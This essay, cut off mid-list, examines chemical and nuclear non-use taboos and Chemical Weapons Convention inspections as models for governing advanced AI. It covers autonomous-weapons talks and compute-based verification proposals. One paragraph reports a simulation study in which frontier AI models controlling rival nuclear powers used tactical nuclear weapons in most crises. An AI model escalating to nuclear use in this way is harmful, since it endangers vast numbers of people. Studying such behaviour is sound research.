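# Non-use taboos and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for governing advanced AI

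## How the chemical and nuclear taboos formed

Armies used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and only a few have used gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. The nuclear powers have not accepted a similar ban on nuclear weapons. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think the most dangerous AI systems could be governed by making them as disreputable as gas, by inspecting them as the CWC's inspectors check chemical plants, or both. Whether the history supports this depends on why states held back from using these weapons, and political scientists disagree about the reasons.

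A norm is a standard of right and wrong behaviour for a certain kind of actor. Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon and to those who use or seek it. A non-use taboo is a shared prohibition so strong that people treat using the weapon as illegitimate in itself, before anyone weighs costs and benefits. Tannenwald (2005) insists in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the taboo is the belief, not the behaviour. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore do not prove that a taboo exists. States may have been deterred by fear of retaliation in kind, or they may have had no good use for the weapon.

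Some cases can help distinguish between deterrence, low military value and taboo as explanations for non-use. Deterrence should not restrain a state whose enemy cannot retaliate, and low military value should not restrain a general who thinks the weapon would work better than any available alternative. A taboo should restrain both, and its influence should be evident in how officials talk when they are tempted to use the weapon.

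### Poison gas

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks cruelty explains rather little of the stigma on gas. New weapons have often met moral protest. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price gave the crossbow, early firearms and submarines as examples, all of which militaries went on to adopt.

Some men who lived through gas attacks did not consider gas the worst thing in the trenches. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) cites Erich Maria Remarque, whose soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks above all, and the strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, a gas casualty who later recommended gas as the more humane weapon. Advocates of gas also had casualty figures to support their case. Britain listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 percent, died, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*,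 though documents declassified later showed that the official count left out whole categories of victims.

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) examined why gas became taboo, using a method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogy traces how people came to class a practice as normal or shameful. It looks for accidents and for struggles over who gets to define decent conduct, rather than assuming that the purpose a rule serves today explains its origin.

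The first accident came in 1899, when delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gases. Nobody had such shells, so the delegates gave up nothing, and Price calls the promise "almost a throwaway". As a result, though, gas carried a legal and moral stigma before it was ever used in battle, unlike the crossbow.

The ban then failed. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in April 1915, and both sides went on to use gas shells. By 1918, according to The Trench, front-line soldiers counted gas as one nuisance among rain, rats and shelling. Yet gas was still controversial even when used against soldiers, whereas other weapons caused outrage when armies used them on civilians or the wounded. Civilians had seldom encountered gas, so they never got used to it as they later did to aerial bombing.

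The rule against gas warfare nearly lapsed at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. An expert subcommittee concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of gases with large peacetime uses, and that the only practicable limit was a ban on using gas against cities. The day it reported, the American delegate Elihu Root countered with a resolution that borrowed language the victors had written into the Versailles Treaty to disarm Germany. The conference adopted Root's text. The resulting treaty failed, but it led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas in war. The US Chemical Warfare Service's lurid, exaggerated reports of what gas could do also helped the ban, though by 1926 members of the Service were trying to retract them. The Protocol did not restrict stockpiles, and most states reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice it was a promise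 not to use gas first.

Many people expected the Second World War to be a chemical war. Price gives more than one reason why it was not, at least on the European battlefields. He grants that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, who had no scruple about using gas in the concentration camps. But the ban also limited funding for chemical weapons. President Roosevelt opposed gas, and American officers who asked for chemical supplies did not get the money, so they concluded that they were too poorly equipped to start a chemical war. The Germans concluded the same about themselves. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who found that the Allies still came very close to a full chemical onslaught.

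Afterwards, people began to cite non-use itself as an argument against chemical weapons. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq's use of gas, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them, though nobody in the room knew why he had not. By then, Price says, people condemned gas because civilised states did not use it, and they no longer debated whether it was really crueller than high explosive.

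Low military value is a poor explanation for the non-use of gas. Brigadier General Alden Waitt judged gas the most promising weapon against Japanese cave defences in the Pacific, where a great many Americans died in the fighting, but the United States still did not use it. Deterrence explains more than Price allows. He points to scores of wars in which a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none, which is a real difficulty for the theory. But when states did use gas after 1918, the victims could seldom reply in kind. Italy used it against Ethiopians, Japan against the Chinese, and Iraq against its own Kurds. Price answers that the rule began as a code among "civilised" powers, who quietly tolerated gas elsewhere. He may be right, but this also means that for decades the taboo was weakest where deterrence was absent, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

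Governments still tolerated chemical attacks in the 1980s, when they responded weakly to Iraq's use of gas. They then negotiated the CWC, which opened for signature in 1993. By that time gas, once a feared weapon of the industrial powers, had also become known as the "poor man's atomic bomb". The great powers had better weapons, so they had good reason to treat states that had it as pariahs.

### Syria as a test

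In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. In October, Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied having used gas, thereby conceding that no legitimate state would. Nobody tried to defend gas as humane, as Germany had done in the First World War. Outside powers that had watched 100,000 people die by other means threatened to act, and Syria joined the CWC. On this view, a norm can remain valid when someone breaks it, and observers should watch how the violator justifies the act and how others respond.

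The attacks continued, however. Kasapoğlu (2019), in *Beyond Obama's Red Lines*, put the total at 336 chemical strikes over the course of the war, attributed an estimated 98 percent to government forces, and found that Syrian planners treated the weapons as tactical arms for battlefield use, not as a last resort. This is close to treating gas as an ordinary weapon, which the taboo is supposed to prevent. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, acknowledged significant violations but concluded that the taboo had not eroded overall, based on the reactions of third parties, the fit between belief and practice, and the state of the institutions. A book also called *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* departs much further from Price's view, arguing that applying the taboo made the crisis worse.

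In 2013 Price predicted that the Syrian attacks would not set off a stampede of imitators, and gas has not returned to general use in warfare. He also argued that Syria's denials reinforced the norm, but if they did, they did not restrain the Syrian government. A theory that counts both compliance and denied violations as evidence for a norm also risks leaving nothing that could count against it. Price's indicators avoid this problem only if some pattern of reactions would count as failure, and several years of repeated use with little punishment must come close to that.

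### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear taboo formed despite opposition from the United States, the most powerful state in the world. Nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the US Air Force planned to bomb enemy cities the same way in any future war. Tannenwald identifies four pathways by which this changed: pressure from social movements; one power's efforts to stigmatise a weapon its rival depended on; the conscience or judgement of individual leaders; and repetition, as each crisis that passed without nuclear use made the next use harder to defend.

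President Truman, despite his reputation as unrepentant, halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and in 1946 he put the weapons under a civilian commission instead of the military. Poison gas also influenced the nuclear taboo. In the months after the war, American officials worried that radiation sickness would make people think of gas, and they played down the evidence. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic, chemical and biological arms in a new category, weapons of mass destruction.

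Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests after 1954 then set off public protests across North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army, so it stood to gain from any rule against nuclear use and pushed for one. A communist-led peace council started the Stockholm petition of 1950, which 500 million people signed. From 1961, non-aligned states used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling for a ban on nuclear use. Tannenwald argues that none of these forces would have been enough alone. Soviet propaganda worked because many people who had no sympathy for the Soviet Union already shared the view it promoted.

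The Eisenhower administration resisted the nuclear taboo. In October 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo." That month President Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available like other munitions. For about five years Dulles tried to persuade people to accept the smaller, "tactical" ones as ordinary arms, but he failed. By 1957 he was conceding that world opinion would not yet accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and in 1958 Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than even the new thermonuclear weapons.

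These records are Tannenwald's best evidence because they come from private meetings of men who wanted to remove the constraint. They are evidence against low military value as an explanation, since planners in the 1950s thought tactical nuclear weapons were cheap and effective. They are also evidence against deterrence, though less clearly. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge, and neither the United States in Vietnam nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan used nuclear weapons, although their enemies had none.

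Prudence is a harder rival explanation to dismiss. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, prefers to speak of a "tradition of nonuse", which leaders maintain because they fear the precedent that breaking it would set. Tannenwald replies that leaders talked of obligation as well as caution. That is true of Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, who thought a nuclear strike would leave the country with "the mark of Cain". It is less true of Dulles, or of Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who by Tannenwald's own account felt bound by other people's beliefs without necessarily sharing them. Such leaders weigh the reaction to breaking the taboo alongside other consequences. The prospect of that reaction can be a strong deterrent, but only as long as other people still object to nuclear use.

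Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo is complete or was inevitable. Nuclear states still keep arsenals and plans for using them. She writes that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

### How much the public minds

Revulsion among ordinary people may have helped to stop Dulles. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how deep such revulsion goes with a survey experiment. Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons site in Syria that the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success. When both strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Opponents of the nuclear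 strike mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) pointed out that a taboo should not give way so easily to costs and benefits.

In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino recast Truman's dilemma as a modern war with Iran, and 60 percent of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Yet support for dropping both bombs on Japan had fallen from 53.5 percent in the earlier poll to 28.5 percent in 2015, according to War on the Rocks. Schwartz (2024) ran similar scenarios in the United States and India and reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried out the strike. None of the imagined targets had nuclear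 weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on experiments with the Iran scenario since 2019, finds no general human attitude toward nuclear use; answers depend on context, cognition and the individual.

Most Americans still support the nuclear taboo when asked about it in the abstract. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent of Americans said that a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. People seem to hold the rule sincerely but drop it when a scenario gives them a good enough reason, which is roughly what one would expect from Sagan's prudential reading.

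It is unclear how much the surveys weaken Tannenwald's argument. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the survey literature theoretically problematic. One reason for caution is that Tannenwald locates the taboo in the international community as a whole, in what governments must justify to one another and what they expect to suffer if they cannot. Survey respondents face none of that pressure. Still, the surveys show that a president who wanted to use the bomb could probably find many Americans who would support it, so the restraint cannot rest on American public opinion alone.

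Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three frontier AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and tactical nuclear weapons went off in 95 percent of them. The models treated all-out nuclear war as something to avoid, but Payne found little sign in their reasoning of the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

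## The case for building a norm against dangerous AI

People who want to start with norms usually accept that AI is hard to inspect, and for many of them that is the reason to start there. If an inspector cannot tell what a piece of software will do, a lot depends on whether governments, officers and engineers want to build it, and norms influence what people want. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Among these works, the writers on arms control drew on norms, openness between rivals and communities of experts where formal verification seemed intractable.

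### Three lessons from nuclear history

Arms control for AI looks hopeless to people who believe that an arms race is inevitable and that states ignore calls for restraint whenever restraint would require them to give something up. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, compared military AI with the nuclear record and drew three lessons, about norms, experts and accidents.

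Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states write them into treaties, agencies and routines that outlast the government of the day. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty states might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them now. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, institutionalised the norm against the spread of these weapons. Scott Sagan suggested in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that the treaty may have changed what governments wanted. France's first nuclear test, in 1960, brought it prestige, but by the 1990s Ukraine could gain standing by giving up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

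This suggests that a treaty could make the most worrying military AI systems disreputable before most states have them, and so make governments less keen to get them. However, the nuclear record does not show how much of the restraint came from the norm, because many of the states that gave up on the bomb had American protection or faced American pressure, and the bomb was expensive. Maas's argument requires only that norms helped.

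Maas also concedes that the two technologies differ. Nuclear weapons are a single kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz reports that, for this reason, Maas does not regard the competition over AI as a whole as an arms race. Hatz also lists him among the scholars who stress how hard AI is to verify. No government is going to do without AI the way Sweden could do without a bomb, so a norm on this model would have to single out particular systems or uses.

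Maas's second lesson is that organised experts can bring about arms control. They do so as an "epistemic community", a group of specialists who agree on how a problem works and have influence with governments. The political scientist Emanuel Adler described the best-known nuclear example in 1992. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists concluded that missile defences could make war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them and might be tempted to strike first. They persuaded officials in Washington and pressed the idea on Soviet scientists at private conferences. When the American defence secretary put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

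On this view, a fairly small group of AI researchers could do as much as the nuclear scientists did, without a mass movement, if they agreed on which systems are dangerous and why. But AI researchers agree less than the nuclear scientists did. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) also points out that the nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, while AI experts are much closer to commercial interests, and that large sums of money may distort what some of them say about safety. Jones argues in *From nuclear stability to AI safety* that people who have spent their careers on nuclear policy should help govern AI.

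The third lesson is about accidents, and it makes the case for norms much more demanding. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" in a 1984 book, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the way a system is built, even if they are rare. They happen in systems whose parts both interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards does not reliably help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

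On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off before officers compared the screens with the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

Maas expects many, though not all, military AI applications to remain open to accidents of this kind. He concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and means that a person should understand and be able to direct what a weapon does. A person who has seconds to approve the output of a system that nobody fully understands has control only in name. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) focused on accidents, noting that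 discussion had centred on a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody would answer for what a machine did.

The 1979 alarm both supports and complicates Maas's argument. Human control worked that day because the officers had a few minutes and an independent source of data, but AI in weapons tends to take away that time.

If Maas is right, a rule that keeps a person in charge cannot make a dangerous system safe, and some systems should not enter service at all. Most of the norms that governments have accepted so far only require human control. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no dedicated framework for AI in nuclear forces and observed that existing initiatives concentrate on human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep that control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future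 of Strategic Stability* treats their agreement as a sign that rivals can share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war, and adds that sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Human control over the launch decision addresses only part of this risk, since the person deciding may still be relying on a warning system that is wrong.

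### Technologies that states gave up

States have given up powerful technologies, contrary to a common objection, and Maas's later work on technological restraint collects examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radiological weapons meant to poison ground, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency closed a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

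According to Maas, treaty commitments, public pressure or moral concern seem to have been decisive in only a few of these cases. Other projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that they would not work. Maas also argues that people overlook restraint, partly because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the weapons that were never built. Later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, so they mistake decisions to hold back for engineering failures.

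These cases are a fair warning against thinking restraint impossible, but they cannot show how common restraint is without a count of the tempting technologies that states went ahead with. Maas acknowledges that past restraint was easier where a project would take a long time, might fail and offered nothing to sell along the way, where one institution owned it, or where the public disliked it. These conditions are missing or weaker for AI. Maas also does not say that restraint on advanced AI is desirable now, and recommends studying it as a backup.

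McNamara extends Maas's lessons from military AI to AI safety more broadly. A treaty like the NPT could attach stigma to governments that seek an advantage from particularly dangerous kinds of AI. McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the shame that falls on governments considering operating outside the NPT, whereas Tannenwald uses it to mean the taboo on using the bomb. The NPT norm is the closer model for AI because AI proposals often cover building a system as well as using it. It is also the weaker norm, since five states joined the treaty with nuclear arsenals and still have them more than half a century after it took effect.

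McNamara sees further limits to the parallel. The NPT came into force about 25 years after the first bombs. Many AI systems, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to copy once someone has paid to develop them, so stigma alone would be hard to sustain. McNamara would therefore add licensing and tracking of the chips used to train models. Governments would also have to agree on which AI dangers to forbid. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military ones, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though even that looked unlikely in early 2024.

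McNamara proposes using a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT) until a treaty is possible. One power takes a limited step to reduce risk without waiting for an agreement, announces it, and keeps pressing its rivals to do the same. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, because it cares less about military advantage in AI than the United States, China or Russia do, and is behind in the race anyway. But being behind also weakens the plan, because a slowdown by the EU would do little to reassure its rivals, and neither the United States nor China would have to respond.

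### What the norm would forbid

Campaigners have proposed norms against autonomous weapons, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and superintelligence. The arguments for these norms overlap, but a taboo would have to serve a different purpose in each case.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They are the closest match to poison gas, because soldiers use them on battlefields and critics can point to their victims. Maas and colleagues consider swarms of them as a possible global catastrophic risk, and examine the barriers and disincentives that might stop anyone from using them to cause a catastrophe. The leading proposal is a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit some systems and restrict others. A norm of this kind would not cover civilian AI, including a civilian system that escaped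 its makers' control.

A norm against using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could draw on existing taboos. The CWC already prohibits making nerve agent as a weapon, whether the maker gets help from a chatbot or a textbook. The norm would add a duty on whoever built the chatbot. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 a wider appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

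This norm is probably the easiest of the three to defend in public, because hardly anyone will argue for a right to create a plague. It is harder to tell when a developer has broken it. A model that helps a chemist develop a pesticide may help someone else develop a weapon, and a developer can accept the norm and still release a model after misjudging what it can do. The threat of disgrace is less likely to deter that developer, because it works best on people who know they are doing something wrong.

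The most ambitious norm would forbid developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued against developing superintelligence in articles in 2026.

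The statement is not strictly a call for a taboo, because it names conditions for ending the ban. Campaigners may still hope for the stigma that goes with a taboo, and the 1899 Hague promise on gas shells is a loose precedent. But the delegates gave up nothing by making that promise, whereas companies are now spending enormous sums on more capable AI, and some openly say that superintelligence is their goal.

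Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of AI development. This differs from prohibition, although the two often appear together in the news. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly can still regard building it as respectable work, and may be doing it, whereas prohibition makes the work itself illegitimate, at least for now. A slower pace might give governments time to build a norm, but it disgraces no one, and a company that went too fast would look reckless rather than criminal. Similarly, the nuclear powers' treaties capped the number of missiles without making it shameful to have them.

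### The talks on autonomous weapons

The norm against autonomous weapons is the only one that states have negotiated over at length. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair then wrote and revised a draft. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using it as a basis. On 5 September 2026 nearly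 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks.

In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in Geneva during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law.

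The decision fell to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In a video message, he asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written by a supporter of a treaty. It reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, but that a clear majority still backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. During Friday night the majority made a series of concessions. The "protocol" became an instrument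 with "binding and non-binding elements", and by about two in the morning it was just an instrument, to include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions and to the word "negotiate". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open negotiations failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Activists blamed Russia above all, and also the United States. The Jerusalem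 Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent.

Supporters of norms have some reason for hope, because the nuclear taboo also grew despite American resistance. Russia's objections to a few words suggest that it expects even a weak text to put it at some disadvantage. But the nuclear taboo grew stronger with each crisis that passed without nuclear use, while a norm against autonomous weapons may weaken over time, because each unpunished use makes the next look more ordinary. According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already been used in a few places, though not yet on a large scale.

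Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, after the same consensus rule had produced only a partial limit. Most countries joined the resulting 1997 ban, but Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted landmines for their borders with Russia and Belarus.

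## The case for copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections

A government that gives up a weapon wants to know whether its rivals have given it up too. Members of the CWC try to find out through declarations and inspections in a civilian industry that makes medicines, pesticides and plastics, sometimes from the same ingredients as poison gas. This approach appeals to people who write about AI because AI also has far more civilian uses than military ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, carries out the inspections.

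### A ban on purposes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, set out in Article II, every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a village. The negotiators could not simply ban toxic chemicals, because industry uses some of the gases of the First World War, such as chlorine and phosgene, in enormous quantities. A list of banned substances would not have been enough either, because chemists could make substances that were not on it.

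The rule also covers poisons that the negotiators did not have in mind. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK concluded that someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, but it is not on any of the treaty's lists. The OPCW's Director-General replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

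### What companies must declare

The general purpose criterion defines what is forbidden but not where inspectors should look. The treaty establishes that through three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a Verification Annex that sets the quantities at which a plant becomes subject to verification.

Schedule 1 holds chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, such as sarin and VX. A country may keep no more than one tonne of them, for research, medical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with some commercial uses. Companies must declare any plant that handles more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in a year (a kilogram, 100 kilograms or a tonne, depending on the chemical), and the plant becomes open to inspection at ten times that amount. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. Companies must declare a plant above 30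 tonnes a year, and it becomes open to inspection above 200.

The treaty also covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but could switch to making them. A site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals must generally be declared. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

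Each member has to pass its own laws and set up a National Authority, which collects companies' declarations and deals with the OPCW, so companies do not report to the OPCW directly. The British authority is part of the energy department and reports to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licences, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

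The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, about 130 of them at plants without scheduled chemicals. By early October its inspectors had done 154, in 37 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Before the pandemic they usually did 241 a year, and members have agreed a budget that restores that number in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. Thousands of sites are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit.

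Chemical companies helped shape these rules. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, their representatives promised to support a ban, and some firms let governments rehearse inspections in working plants. Companies worried most about trade secrets, so the treaty limits inspectors to the information they need and binds them to confidentiality. Companies also had reasons to want the treaty, which cleared them of any association with poison gas and restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Article XI provides members with help in peaceful chemistry, and the OPCW (2025) reports to them each year on its work.

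The ban cost chemical companies little because they did not make their money from nerve agents. AI companies would have to give up their main line of business, so they are unlikely to be as helpful.

### Inspections on demand

Routine inspections check declared sites, and a government that meant to cheat would probably make its chemical weapons somewhere else. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. The Director-General picks the team and gives the state at least 12 hours' notice of its arrival. The state may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, and it may propose a way to show that it is complying without giving full access.

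The inspection can go ahead without approval from the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which can stop it only if three-quarters of all members find, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so a government cannot block an inspection this way with the support of only a few powerful allies.

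No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known ever to have demanded a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Governments may hold back because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or because the request could expose their intelligence sources. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is no record under the convention of what happens when inspectors arrive uninvited at a site that a government wants to hide.

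### What AI proposals take from the treaty

People usually argue for inspections by comparing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares the two treaties and three other security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. The biological treaty took effect in 1975 and relies on its members to report on themselves, with help from a support unit of three full-time staff. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, which employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Other governments learned of its scale only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Members later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because a country could still have hidden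 a weapons programme in facilities it did not have to declare.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. Biopreparat shows that a treaty without inspectors can miss a huge weapons programme, but not that inspectors would have found it. The American worry about undeclared facilities would also apply to small data centres.

Their other lessons are about getting states to join and stay. The OPCW reserves Council seats in each region for the members with the most advanced chemical industries, and an AI body could similarly reserve seats for the leading AI powers. It could also share safe AI applications with members, as the OPCW does with peaceful uses of chemistry. They offer less on enforcement, since the OPCW can recommend sanctions or refer a serious violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

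An AI treaty would also need something that inspectors can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing power, or "compute". It names the CWC as one of its models for a "pause button" that would stop the largest training runs. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, on specialised chips. Regulators can estimate that number before training starts, whereas tests on a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The plan includes a global registry of chips, much like the CWC's declarations, and checks on who buys them. It also includes limits built into the chips, which have no equivalent in chemistry. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of this hardware is not ready.

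Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft would:

- ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
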